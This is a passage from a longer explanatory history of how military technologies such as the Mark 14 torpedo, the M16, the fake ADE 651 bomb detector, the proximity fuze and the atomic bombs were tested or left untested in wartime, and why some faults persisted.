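In 1990, as American troops gathered in Saudi Arabia, the Pentagon feared that Iraq would attack them with nerve gas or botulinum toxin. It had two possible protections, neither approved for the purpose. The first, pyridostigmine bromide, was an old treatment for the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. It temporarily binds to some of the enzyme that nerve gas destroys, shielding that portion from an attack, but it protects people only in combination with antidotes given after exposure. The second, botulinum toxoid, was a vaccine previously given mainly to laboratory workers.

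Researchers could not ethically expose volunteers to nerve gas to see whether pyridostigmine protected them, so the evidence of benefit came from animals. American law required consent for investigational drugs, except where consent was "not feasible". On 21 December 1990, the Food and Drug Administration issued a rule that applied this exception to combat. The Pentagon could ask the agency to waive consent for a particular drug in a particular operation if no satisfactory alternative existed and an ethics board had reviewed the request. The Pentagon argued that a soldier who refused protection could endanger the whole unit. The agency granted waivers for pyridostigmine and botulinum toxoid, although commanders in the Gulf later made the toxoid voluntary.

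An unnamed soldier sued in January 1991 (*Doe v. Sullivan*), and a federal district court dismissed the suit that month. In July, after the war had ended, an appeals court upheld the rule in an opinion by Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The court decided that the agency could reasonably read "not feasible" to cover a battlefield, but did not rule on whether the drugs were safe or effective.

About 250,000 troops took at least some pyridostigmine, and about 8,000 received the toxoid. Iraq did not attack them with the weapons these were meant to protect against, so the war produced no evidence of benefit. It could have produced good evidence about harm, but soldiers took the pills themselves on their commanders' orders, and the military kept no systematic record of how many each soldier took. The pills' immediate side effects were easy to notice. In a 1991 survey covering 41,650 soldiers, medical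 officers estimated that about half had stomach or bowel symptoms and about 1 per cent sought medical help.

Many veterans later developed lasting fatigue, pain and memory problems. To study whether pyridostigmine contributed, researchers had to ask veterans years later how many pills they had taken, and ill people may search their memories harder than healthy people. In 2000 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, found the evidence too poor to say whether the drug caused long-term illness. In 2008 a committee advising the Department of Veterans Affairs, which looked at a wider range of evidence, including animal experiments, concluded that the drug was one of the causes. Keeping better records in 1991 would have taken little effort and might have settled whether it was. The later changes to the law on consent did not depend on the answer.

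### A clotting drug in Iraq

Recombinant factor VIIa is a manufactured version of a protein that helps blood clot. American regulators approved it in 1999 for some people with haemophilia. Army surgeons in Iraq began giving it to wounded soldiers who were bleeding heavily. Regulators had not approved this use, but doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses. The *Baltimore Sun* reported that military doctors had given it to more than 1,000 patients by November 2006.

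Surgeons had reason to hope that factor VIIa would save lives, because bleeding was the main cause of preventable death in combat and they had seen it stop after an injection. In 2008, Philip Spinella and colleagues published a study of 124 severely wounded patients who had needed massive transfusions. Of those who received the drug, 31 per cent died within 30 days, against 51 per cent of the others. But surgeons had chosen who got it. They may have held back an expensive treatment from patients who seemed beyond saving, and patients who died quickly had little chance to receive it. A later military study compared about 500 recipients with similar casualties and found no clear difference in survival.

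Randomised trials also failed to show that the drug saved lives. In trials that Kenneth Boffard and colleagues published in 2005, it reduced the need for transfusion in patients with blunt injuries, such as those from car crashes, but did not significantly reduce deaths. A larger trial, CONTROL, stopped after enrolling 573 of a planned 1,502 patients because so few were dying that it was unlikely to show a benefit. Among its patients with blunt injuries, 11.0 per cent died with the drug and 10.7 per cent without it.

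The danger was also hard for doctors to see. The drug could cause clots in arteries, which lead to strokes and heart attacks, but badly wounded people often develop clots anyway. In 2010, Marcel Levi and colleagues pooled 35 randomised trials covering bleeding from many causes. Arterial clots occurred in 5.5 per cent of people who received factor VIIa and 3.2 per cent of those who received a placebo. At those rates, a surgeon who treated 50 patients with the drug would have seen about one extra clot, too few to detect. This is why years of bedside experience had not settled the question. Most of the trial patients were not young soldiers, and the risk rose with age, so the figures don't show how many soldiers the drug harmed.

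### The return of the tourniquet

Before the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, many doctors taught that a tourniquet, a tight band that stops bleeding from a limb, should be a last resort because it can destroy nerves and muscle if left on too long. But there was evidence from Vietnam that soldiers had bled to death from arm and leg wounds that a tourniquet might have controlled. Army researchers tested several designs on volunteers, found that some failed to stop the blood flow, and used the results to help choose which to issue.

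John Kragh and colleagues then followed 232 casualties who arrived at a military hospital in Baghdad in 2006 with tourniquets on their limbs. Of the patients who got a tourniquet before going into shock, 90 per cent survived, compared with 10 per cent of those who got one afterwards. Patients already in shock were probably worse hurt, which would explain some of the difference, but the gap is very large and the mechanism is obvious. The researchers also looked for the feared harm, and found a few temporary nerve injuries but no limb lost because of a tourniquet alone.

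Brian Eastridge and colleagues studied 4,596 American battlefield deaths between 2001 and 2011. Bleeding from the limbs caused about 23 deaths a year before the Army issued tourniquets widely, and 3.5 a year by the end of the period. Fighting and medical care also changed over that decade, so this evidence too is imperfect, but it agrees with the hospital records and with what medics could see when they tightened the strap.

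### Why some of these risks paid off

Penicillin and tourniquets had effects large enough to show up in simple records. Any effect of factor VIIa was too small for that, and better records alone could not solve the problem, because surgeons chose which patients received the drug and the results reflected those choices as well as the drug itself. Only random allocation could separate the drug's effect from the surgeons' judgment.

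Records mattered most when the harm was slow to appear. Without lot numbers, the Army might have taken the Navy's good health as evidence that the yellow fever vaccine was safe and gone on using it for months. Nobody can now reconstruct the doses of pyridostigmine that soldiers took. Records mattered less for tourniquets, because the hospital treating the patient would see any damage to the leg within hours or days.

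Scarcity also protected the first patients given penicillin. Keefer had so little of it that he had to start with patients who were likely to die without it, and he learned from each of them before factories could make enough to meet demand. The yellow fever vaccine, by contrast, was free, and by early 1942 there was enough for the whole Army. Its makers had shipped nearly all of the serum-based doses before anyone linked them to the jaundice.

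## How did defective weapons and fake detectors stay in use?

The Surgeon General stopped use of the suspect yellow fever vaccine two days after investigators advised it. Some faulty equipment, however, has stayed in use for years after the people who depended on it began to complain. American submarines went to war in 1941 with a torpedo that took 21 months to fix. American soldiers in Vietnam had a rifle that jammed in firefights, and Iraqi police looked for car bombs with a device that had no working parts.

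### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14, the standard torpedo of the US Navy's newer submarines, had two triggers. A secret magnetic device was meant to sense a ship's steel disturbing the Earth's magnetic field and set off the warhead underneath the ship, where the hull had no armour. If the torpedo hit the hull instead, the shock was meant to release a firing pin. Both triggers were faulty, and the torpedo also ran about ten feet too deep.

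The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance designed, built and tested torpedoes at its station in Newport, Rhode Island. In the Bureau's official history, *U.S. Navy Bureau of Ordnance in World War II*, Rowland and Boyd blame its peacetime testing for the torpedoes' faults. Their chapter *Torpedoes* explains how Newport missed the depth error for years. The torpedo measured its depth by the water pressure at an opening near the tail, where the flow of water past a moving torpedo gave a false reading. Newport checked the depth with a recorder that had the same flaw, so the two instruments agreed. Engineers sometimes also fired torpedoes through nets, but nets hang crookedly in a current, and when the results conflicted, the engineers trusted the recorder.

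The test torpedoes also carried a light practice head, so that they would float and the Navy could reuse them. As the Bureau made the real warhead heavier, the practice head became a worse imitation of it. In exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damage, and nobody measured how far under they went. In 1938, destroyers practising in 90 feet of water off California recovered torpedoes with mud on their heads. The Bureau's investigator blamed poor maintenance and rough handling.

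A torpedo cost about $10,000, and the Navy did not want to destroy torpedoes or target ships. It fired the magnetic exploder at a real hull only twice, both times in 1926. One shot sank the target, an old submarine, and the other passed beneath it without exploding, according to The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*. The Bureau's history mentions only the success. The Navy later offered the Bureau a destroyer due for scrapping, but it forbade a live warhead and wanted the Bureau to pay for refloating the ship if she sank. The Bureau declined the offer.

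Secrecy kept the exploder from the people most likely to find its faults. The fleet did not know it existed until 1941, and the Bureau kept the only manual in a safe. In 1939 Newport reported that some exploders were going off early for no known reason. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that Newport's engineers were not testing the device properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

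None of this was wartime haste. The Navy had 15 years of peace after 1926 in which to fire a third shot.

### How one fault hid the next

On 24 December 1941, the submarine *Sargo* fired eight torpedoes at two ships without result. When two more ships appeared, her captain, Tyrell Jacobs, tracked them for nearly an hour and fired two torpedoes at each from about 1,000 yards. Those failed too. After another miss, Jacobs broke radio silence to question the torpedo's reliability. The Bureau of Ordnance sent an expert, who found nothing wrong with the crew's maintenance or procedures but blamed the crew anyway. He had set the gyroscope backwards in one of the trial torpedoes, and *Sargo*'s torpedo officer caught the mistake.

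Charles Lockwood, the new commander of the submarines based in western Australia, tested how deep the torpedoes ran by having them fired at a net. On 20 June 1942 the submarine *Skipjack* fired a torpedo set to run at 10 feet, and it cut the net at 25 feet. After two more shots the next day, Lockwood's staff calculated that the torpedoes ran an average of 11 feet too deep. The test took only three torpedoes, but American submarines had already fired about 800 in combat. The Bureau resisted the result until Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened. On 1 August the Bureau told the fleet that the torpedo ran ten feet deeper than set.

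Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned history site, adds that Newport's tests in October 1941 suggested an error of four feet, which nobody reported to the submarine commands. If that is right, the Bureau had evidence of part of the problem before the United States entered the war.

The depth error had been hiding the magnetic exploder's fault. Early in 1942 the Bureau advised crews to set torpedoes to run ten feet below the enemy's keel. Because of the error, they ran about twenty feet below it, often too far for the exploder to sense the ship. Once crews corrected the depth, the exploder could sense the ship, but it sometimes went off as much as 50 feet too soon. Through a periscope this looked like a hit. Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* describes submariners who saw apparently solid hits while the targets steamed on. In April 1943 the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three aircraft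 carriers from 880 yards, and her crew heard seven explosions. Intelligence later showed all seven were premature.

Premature explosions in turn hid the faulty firing pin, because a torpedo that blew up early never reached the hull. Sometimes two faults cancelled out, as when a torpedo aimed at a ship's side ran too deep and passed underneath, but the magnetic exploder damaged the ship anyway.

Submariners thought about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau put the figure at 2 per cent. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic exploder in June 1943, according to The Submarine Review and NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. The Bureau's history dates the order a month later, to 24 July.

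On that day the submarine *Tinosa* stopped a huge Japanese tanker with its first torpedoes. Its captain, Lawrence Daspit, moved to a perfect firing position, 875 yards away and square to the tanker's side. He fired nine more torpedoes and watched every one fail. He took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where experts found nothing wrong with it.

Lockwood, who now commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, had torpedoes fired into the cliffs of the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe. His staff also dropped warheads filled with sand onto steel plates from 90 feet up, so that they hit at about 45 knots, almost the torpedo's top speed. When the warhead struck squarely, 70 per cent of the exploders failed. The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path, and the shock of a direct hit jammed it against its guides. The design had worked in slower torpedoes. Half as many exploders failed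 when the blow was glancing, so the square hits that captains had trained to make were the most likely to fail. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made a lighter pin, and submarines took the first corrected exploders to sea in September 1943.

A hypothetical example shows why fixing the faults one at a time was so discouraging. If each of three independent faults spoils half of all well-aimed shots, only one in eight succeeds. Fixing one fault raises this to one in four, but most well-aimed shots still fail, so captains have little reason to believe that anything has improved.

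### Why the Bureau doubted the fleet

The Bureau had some honest reasons for its doubts. In mid-1943 the submarine command itself reported over 600 hits and only nine contact exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes. Some captains hit with more than 60 per cent of their shots, while others in the same waters with the same equipment hit with fewer than 10 per cent, so bad aim was a plausible explanation. Even Lockwood at first refused to believe the exploder was faulty, because the depth error seemed to explain the misses.

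*Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a study based on patrol reports and official correspondence, argues that the naval command's denial was inevitable with such a complex and risky weapon. The Submarine Review defends the Bureau by pointing to the much better exploders it later developed. But most of that work came after submariners had isolated the faults. "Inevitable" also seems too strong, since three shots at a net were enough to expose the first fault.

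The war made the torpedoes for those three shots seem hard to spare. The Navy's factories built only about 2,000 submarine torpedoes in 1942, and commanders did not want to use them for tests. At Pearl Harbor, Admiral Thomas Withers cited the shortage when he refused to let crews switch off the magnetic exploder. Each test used up a scarce torpedo, but testing also mattered far more now that men were risking their lives to fire them. The war exposed faults that peacetime thrift had let through and the Navy's peacetime exercises had failed to reveal, but it also delayed their correction.

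The last commander to give up the magnetic exploder was Ralph Christie, who had helped develop it and now led submarines in Australia. He kept it in use for months after Nimitz's order. According to *Torpedoes*, he was dissatisfied with the device but feared the Navy would abandon the idea if he switched it off. His superiors eventually made him do so, and he wrote in his diary, "We are licked."

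### The M16 rifle

The M16 is a light automatic rifle that the US Army first bought in 1963 as an existing commercial design, without its usual development programme. Gas from the burning powder drives the mechanism that ejects the empty cartridge case and loads the next round. Changing the powder can therefore affect how the rifle reloads, even if the bullet flies just as fast.

In 1964 the Army learned that the chemical company Du Pont could not mass-produce the original powder to specification, as Time's *Powder Pains* recounts. Most of the ammunition then used "ball" powder, small round grains made by another company, Olin Mathieson. Ball powder made the M16 fire faster than its specification allowed. Parts broke under the extra stress, rounds failed to feed, and more dirt built up inside. The Department of the Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) concedes that adequate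 tests before the change would have revealed the excessive rate of fire.

In the most serious kind of jam, the empty case stuck in the chamber, the part of the barrel that holds the cartridge. A soldier then had to push it out with a rod from the other end of the barrel, possibly under fire. The chamber had no chrome lining, and in Vietnam it corroded and pitted, which made cases stick.

Soldiers also lacked the means to clean the rifle. In June 1963 the Army officer managing the rifle project passed on a request for a special chamber brush, which both the rifle's designer and an Air Force marksmanship unit thought necessary. The Army did not sign a contract for the brushes until May 1966. In February 1968 some riflemen in Vietnam still had none, although the Army's stores there had plenty.

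In March 1964, the rifle's manufacturer, Colt, told the committee overseeing it that ball powder made the rifle fire too fast. Colt later told the Army that more than half of its new rifles would fail their acceptance test if they had to pass with both ball powder and the original powder. The Army let Colt test with only the original powder, and went on supplying troops mainly with ball powder. By September 1966, American forces had used about 99 million rounds in Vietnam, 89 million of them loaded with ball powder.

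Soldiers wrote home about the jams, and their parents sent the letters to Congress, according to an article by the journalist James Fallows excerpted on the history website Bunk. In May 1967 the House Armed Services Committee appointed three congressmen, led by Richard Ichord, to investigate. Their *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967) followed in October, and the Army's review panel reprinted the report's 31 findings with a reply to each. The report concluded that the failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence". It also found that the government's inspector at the Colt factory had tightened his checks only after reading about the jams in the newspapers, about six months after the project manager had received reports of them.

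The panel accepted 16 of the findings and rejected 10, including the charge of near-criminal negligence. Its most important disagreement with Ichord's subcommittee was about the cause of the jams, which the subcommittee blamed mainly on the powder. The panel agreed that the powder caused most malfunctions, but it attributed the stuck cases to poor cleaning, worn parts and corroded chambers. If the panel was right, going back to the old powder would have made the rifle jam less often but would not have fixed the stuck cases, which were the worst jams.

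The Army's malfunction rates for the M16 only partly show how dangerous its jams were. Before 1962 the rifle had as many as 14 malfunctions per 1,000 rounds. The rate was 3.0 in trials in 1962 and 1963, and 3.4 in 1968. At 3.4, a soldier firing a 20-round magazine had about a 7 per cent chance of at least one malfunction, compared with 25 per cent at 14. But in these figures a jam that takes a second to clear counts the same as a stuck cartridge case. The figures also average over clean and dirty rifles, and later Army tests found that the M16 was about as reliable overall as the older M14 but more sensitive to dirt and poor maintenance.

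Urgency explains some of this history. In December 1965 the American commander in Vietnam asked for the rifle quickly, and the Army sent it without enough cleaning equipment or training. The panel defends that decision because the extra firepower helped units to repel attacks despite the jams. The panel may well be right, since the realistic alternative was the heavier M14, which the Army had found less effective in Vietnam. But this does not justify the shortage of cleaning brushes, which the Army could have bought at any time after 1963, or the change of powder, which came more than a year before the request.

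Bias may have made reports of the M16's jams easier to dismiss. The panel agreed that bias in the Army's weapons agencies had made it hard for senior officials to get objective information. Some critics had complained that the M16 was not lethal enough at 600 to 900 metres, even though the planned rival they were promoting had to be lethal only up to 400. Officials who had learned to discount such criticism could easily have discounted accurate reports of jams too, though the panel gives no direct evidence that they did.

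To fix the rifle, the Army introduced a chrome-lined chamber and a new buffer, a part that slows the mechanism, without tests to show that they would help. In a later trial in Panama, independent testers confirmed that the changes were worthwhile, but found that rifles with the new chamber more often failed to fire when they used ball powder. According to the panel, the project manager warned the Marines in Vietnam about the problems in November 1966 and offered them a team of experts. The Marines refused the offer and received their own M16s the following March.

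### The ADE 651 bomb detector

The ADE 651 was a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna and no power source. Its British maker, Jim McCormick, said it ran on the user's static electricity and could detect explosives up to a kilometre away, through walls and under water. The user inserted a card, supposedly programmed for a particular substance, into a card reader that was an empty box. A Cambridge University laboratory examined one of the cards for the BBC and found only the kind of anti-theft tag that shops use, worth two or three pence.

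Each device cost about £150 to make. Iraq's Interior Ministry bought 800 of them in 2008 for £20 million and 700 in 2009 for £32 million, without competitive bids, but British police later put Iraq's total at 6,000 devices for more than $40 million. Police and soldiers used the devices at hundreds of checkpoints, often instead of searching vehicles by hand, so having a useless detector was worse than having none.

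Tests had repeatedly shown that such devices did not work. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, found that several similar ones did no better than chance. In June 2009 the US Army X-rayed an ADE 651, concluded that it could not detect explosives, and warned its personnel in Iraq. UN peacekeepers in Lebanon bought five, tested them for two days and judged them unfit for use. In November 2009 the *New York Times* reported that two of its Iraqi employees had driven two rifles and ammunition through nine checkpoints using the device, and nobody had found the weapons.

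The Interior Ministry's inspector general had investigated the device in 2008 and advised against buying it. General Jihad al-Jabiri, who headed the ministry's bomb-disposal directorate, defended the device, and the interior minister said it had detected more than 16,000 bombs.

### How a useless detector can seem to work

Suppose one vehicle in 100,000 carries a bomb and a checkpoint handles 1,000 vehicles a day. The detector's antenna swings at random towards one vehicle in 50, so the guards search 20 vehicles and wave 980 through. On 99 days out of 100, no bomb comes through, and all 980 are harmless. Over time, 99.999 per cent of the vehicles the guards wave through contain no bomb, and the percentage would be the same if they chose which vehicles to search by tossing coins.

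When a bomb does arrive, the device misses it 98 per cent of the time. But the bomb goes off elsewhere in the city, and the guards who let it through may never find out. They do see false alarms, but those are easy to explain away. Iraqi police noticed that the device often pointed at people wearing perfume, and McCormick claimed that perfumes contained traces of explosive.

Random searches also succeed sometimes. If one vehicle in 50 contains something illegal, such as an unlicensed gun, guards who search 20 vehicles a day will find something about every two or three days, and may credit the device. The device can even do better than chance without detecting anything, because small, unconscious wrist movements make the antenna swing, and it may point at a driver the guard already suspects. Sniffex, a similar device, failed in public tests whenever the user did not know where the explosives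 were, but the US military nevertheless bought eight.

The ministry's figure of 16,000 bombs is therefore weak evidence even if accurate, because nobody knows how many the guards would have found by searching the same number of vehicles without the device. In a simple, fair test, someone hides explosives in one of ten boxes, and a user who does not know which box it is tries to find them with the device. Over 20 attempts, a useless device will be right twice on average, and has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of being right eight or more times.

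The Belgian police bought one of the devices in 2008 to find drugs in cars, and gave up on it without a formal test after several months with no results. In Baghdad, senior officials had taken bribes to ignore the device's failure. British police arrested McCormick in January 2010, and a London court convicted him of fraud in April 2013 and sentenced him to ten years in prison. An Iraqi court convicted al-Jabiri of taking millions of dollars in bribes from him.

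Bribery explains this purchase better than urgency does. The bombings created demand for a quick alternative to slow searches, but if officials had merely been in a hurry, they could have dropped the detectors as soon as the inspector general reported. Iraqi police were still using fake detectors in July 2016, when the prime minister ordered them to stop after another large bombing in Baghdad.

### Emergency spending without measurement

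Honest buyers can also spend heavily without finding out what works. In 2006 the Pentagon set up the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) to counter the homemade bombs that were killing American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Major Nicholas Dockery, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, cites a congressional audit that found JIEDDO received $18 billion between 2006 and 2011. The organization had no comprehensive plan for measuring whether its purchases worked, so nobody could tell which of them deserved more money.

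Dockery also cites a 2015 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which found that JIEDDO's successor agency had continued or ended eight projects, worth $112.5 million, without assessing them adequately. This was partly because military units had not supplied enough data. The agency made 95 decisions to continue or end projects in that period, so the criticism applies to fewer than one in ten.

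JIEDDO's defenders argue that some of its purchases saved lives. Their best example is the radio jammer, which blocks the signal that detonates a remote-controlled bomb. Engineers can test jammers on a range. As jammers spread in Iraq, bombers turned to wires and pressure plates, which they would have had little reason to do if jamming had failed. This is good evidence that jammers worked against radio-controlled bombs, but it does not show how many lives they saved, because bombers could still kill people by other methods.

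Better measurement was possible. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan used military records to study armoured vehicles, most of which the Pentagon bought through other programmes. They found that replacing lightly protected vehicles with better armoured ones reduced deaths in infantry units, but replacing those with much more expensive mine-resistant trucks did not appreciably reduce deaths further. Commanders could have used such a comparison during the war to decide what to buy next.

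### Who judged the complaints

The torpedo, the rifle and the detector stayed in use partly because the organisations that had approved them also judged the complaints. The Bureau of Ordnance decided whether its torpedo was at fault. The M16's project manager helped decide which rifles the Army accepted, and also received the reports of jams. In Baghdad, complaints about the detector went to a ministry whose bomb-disposal chief was taking bribes from the manufacturer.

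In each case, officials blamed the users. The Bureau suspected that poor maintenance and bad aim caused the torpedo failures, and submariners joked that it defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss". Officials attributed the M16's jams to soldiers who did not clean their rifles, and al-Jabiri said that poor training caused any failures of the detector. The explanation was partly true of the M16, and some submarine captains did shoot badly, which made it more persuasive. Officials could answer each new complaint with it without looking for a fault in the device.

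Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a weapon is faulty, and that a report of failure is three times as likely if it is faulty as if it is sound. One report should raise the official's estimate to about 14 per cent, and three independent reports should raise it to about 59 per cent, enough to justify an urgent test. An official who blames the user for every reported failure will still put the chance at 5 per cent after a hundred reports.

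People outside the approving organisation ended the deadlock with their own evidence. Lockwood had the results of firing torpedoes through a net and at cliffs, as well as decoded Japanese messages that showed which torpedoes had failed. Congress had the soldiers' letters. British officers in Iraq told British police about the detector, and journalists had one of its cards examined.

The head of the Bureau of Ordnance, Admiral William Blandy, eventually ordered that no torpedo device could become standard until the Navy had tested it in conditions as close as possible to battle. His order still left the Bureau to judge its own tests. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recommends independent reviews of new weapons, and Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office in 1983. But independent reviewers are of little use if they can't stop a purchase. Iraq's inspector general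 reached the right conclusion about the detector in 2008, but the ministry still bought it.

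## Which wartime projects tested carefully, and why?

The Bureau of Ordnance, whose torpedo took 21 months to fix, also sponsored the proximity fuze, one of the most carefully tested weapons of the war. The fuze was a small radio in the nose of an anti-aircraft shell. It sent out radio waves and exploded the shell when they echoed off a nearby aircraft. Before then, gunners had to guess how many seconds a shell would take to reach its target and set a timer, and most shells burst in the wrong place.

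### The proximity fuze

A government research group called Section T, led by the physicist Merle Tuve, began work on the fuze in August 1940. Most people thought the idea hopeless, because firing subjects a shell to about 15,000 times the force of gravity and the fuze's radio contained glass tubes. Tuve's group fired components out of guns, found out what broke and redesigned it. A complete fuze first worked in September 1941. In January 1942 the group took a batch made on a pilot production line and fired it over water, where a working fuze bursts the shell just above the surface. About half worked, and the Navy went ahead with production.

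It was enough for half the fuzes to work because a dud wasted only a shell, and a ship under attack fired many. In posted rules that NavWeaps reproduces, Tuve told his staff to aim for "an 80 percent job". A grade of D was good enough in a war, he told them, "but an 'F' is fatal". A fuze that exploded the shell inside the gun would have been that kind of failure, so the designers added safety switches that kept it from arming until the shell was clear of the ship. Tuve wanted stronger evidence that a fuze would not kill the gunners than that it would work.

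Testing continued during mass production. Section T had samples from production lots fired to catch bad lots before they reached ships. Small samples can do this well. Suppose inspectors fire ten fuzes from each lot and reject the lot if two or fewer work. They would reject only about 5 per cent of lots in which half the fuzes work, but 93 per cent of lots in which one in ten works.

On 5 January 1943, the cruiser *Helena* became the first ship to shoot down an aircraft using the new fuze. Defense Media Network quotes an estimate that the quarter of anti-aircraft ammunition fitted with the fuze in 1943 brought down half of the Japanese aircraft destroyed. If so, a shell with the fuze was three times as effective as one without it, although part of the difference may come from which guns used it.

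The same Bureau was paying for constant tests of the fuze while it resisted tests of the torpedo, so wartime urgency cannot explain the difference. Cost explains some of the difference, since a shell was far cheaper than a torpedo. Tuve's civilians also had no earlier design to defend. And while the Bureau blamed submarine crews for duds, Tuve told his staff that any failure in battle was theirs, "regardless of who is technically responsible". Some of the staff went to the war zones to see how the fuze performed.

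### Why the Manhattan Project tested only one of its bombs

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, produced two designs. Its scientists exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity, before the Army dropped one on Nagasaki. They had not exploded a uranium bomb before the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

The uranium bomb used a gun to fire one piece of uranium into another, forming a mass large enough to sustain a chain reaction. The pieces must come together before a stray neutron starts the reaction, or the bomb blows itself apart with little effect. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, recounts that Los Alamos at first planned a gun for plutonium too. In the spring of 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè found signs that this would fail, because the plutonium contained the isotope plutonium-240, whose atoms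 split spontaneously. Plutonium-240 gives off 920 neutrons per gram every second, according to *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017). If it made up 1 per cent of a six-kilogram core, it would release about 55 neutrons in a thousandth of a second, which is roughly how long a gun takes to bring the pieces together.

Further measurements confirmed the problem in July. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, gave priority to another design, called implosion, and reorganised the laboratory around it within weeks. In an implosion bomb, explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it until it can sustain a chain reaction. The squeeze is fast enough to finish before stray neutrons set off the reaction too early, but it has to be almost perfectly even. To achieve this, 32 detonators had to set off thousands of pounds of explosive, cast in blocks that fitted together into a sphere,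 at the same moment.

Los Alamos ran hundreds of experiments on implosion, but most of its scientists were unwilling to use the bomb in war without a full test. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, explained that the step from experiments and theory to a working bomb was enormous, and that a dud over Japan would lose the advantage of surprise and might give the enemy a large amount of plutonium.

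The uranium bomb was different. Carr, writing at Los Alamos, says that the laboratory tested every component and that the odds of a malfunction were "astronomically small". He wrote knowing that the bomb had worked, but there is good reason to believe him. A gun was familiar technology, and experiments on how much uranium would sustain a chain reaction covered most of the new physics. Segrè had also shown that measurements on the material alone could reveal a fatal flaw in a gun bomb. Tests of an implosion bomb's parts were a much poorer guide to whether the whole bomb would work.

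Enriched uranium was also scarce. By the summer of 1945 the factories had produced only enough for one gun bomb, so a test would have used it up. Suppose the gun bomb had a 99 per cent chance of working and the implosion bomb a 70 per cent chance. Testing the gun bomb would have had a 1 per cent chance of finding a fault and would have used up the only bomb, while testing the implosion bomb would have had a 30 per cent chance of finding one and would have used one core from a growing supply. The scientists could leave the uranium bomb untested without lowering their standard because they already had most of the evidence that a test could have given them.

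Urgency did affect Trinity. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted on a 16 July test so that President Truman would know the result when he began negotiating with Stalin at Potsdam. There were too few good explosive blocks, so the head of the explosives division spent a night drilling into faulty ones with a dentist's drill and filling the air pockets. A full-size implosion without plutonium took place only two days before the test. Its first results suggested that the bomb would fail, but Hans Bethe, the head of the theory division, rechecked the data and concluded that it would probably work. The bomb exploded with the force of about 21,000 tons of TNT.

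The laboratory took less care over fallout. In a rehearsal in May, the staff blew up 100 tons of TNT laced with radioactive material to see where the material would go. Three weeks before Trinity, Oppenheimer wrote that no community would receive a serious dose of radiation. The project's doctors set a limit of 75 roentgens over two weeks, whereas the limit for workers at the US Department of Energy is now about 5 a year. Soldiers stood ready to evacuate nearby towns, with a cover story about gas shells, but nobody warned the residents. Carr calls the safety plan "reasonably thorough" but, in hindsight, "somewhat lacking".

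### Could the bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

No test could safely show whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released might fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates this trip to the summer of 1942, while Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) puts it a year later.

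Bethe looked at Teller's calculations, found unjustified assumptions in them and thought ignition extremely unlikely. The full argument appears in a secret Los Alamos report known as LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller himself. It compares two rates. Hot nitrogen gains energy from fusion, but it also heats the electrons around it, and these give off X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so that energy escapes. The fire can spread only if

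energy gained from fusion > energy lost as radiation

The three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough, and that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most any likely reaction could. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The forum post *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, which works through the report, gives the smallest ratio of losses to gains as 1.6.

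That margin applies at about 100 billion degrees, while the bomb heated the air to a few million. To start a fire, a bomb would also have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to about 100 billion degrees. The post estimates that the Trinity bomb had about a hundred-millionth of the energy needed.

The report still ends by mentioning a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and it recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker and Harry Reynolds did so in the early 1950s, with a particle accelerator they built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They found the reaction too weak to be a credible threat, according to a history by Y-12, the weapons plant where they worked. Wiescher and Langanke add that, for security reasons,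 nobody told Zucker directly why the measurement mattered.

The dates make this a weaker example of careful verification. LA-602 dates from 1946, the year after Trinity, and the measurements came later. Konopinski and Teller seem to have written an earlier report in 1943, but it remains unpublished. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to exaggerate the contrast. Even so, the scientists of 1945 had less evidence than one would assume from LA-602.

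In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* points out that a three-in-a-million risk to the 2.3 billion people then alive amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. But Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that LA-602 contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure, Bethe, who considered ignition impossible, suggested that Compton had made it up.

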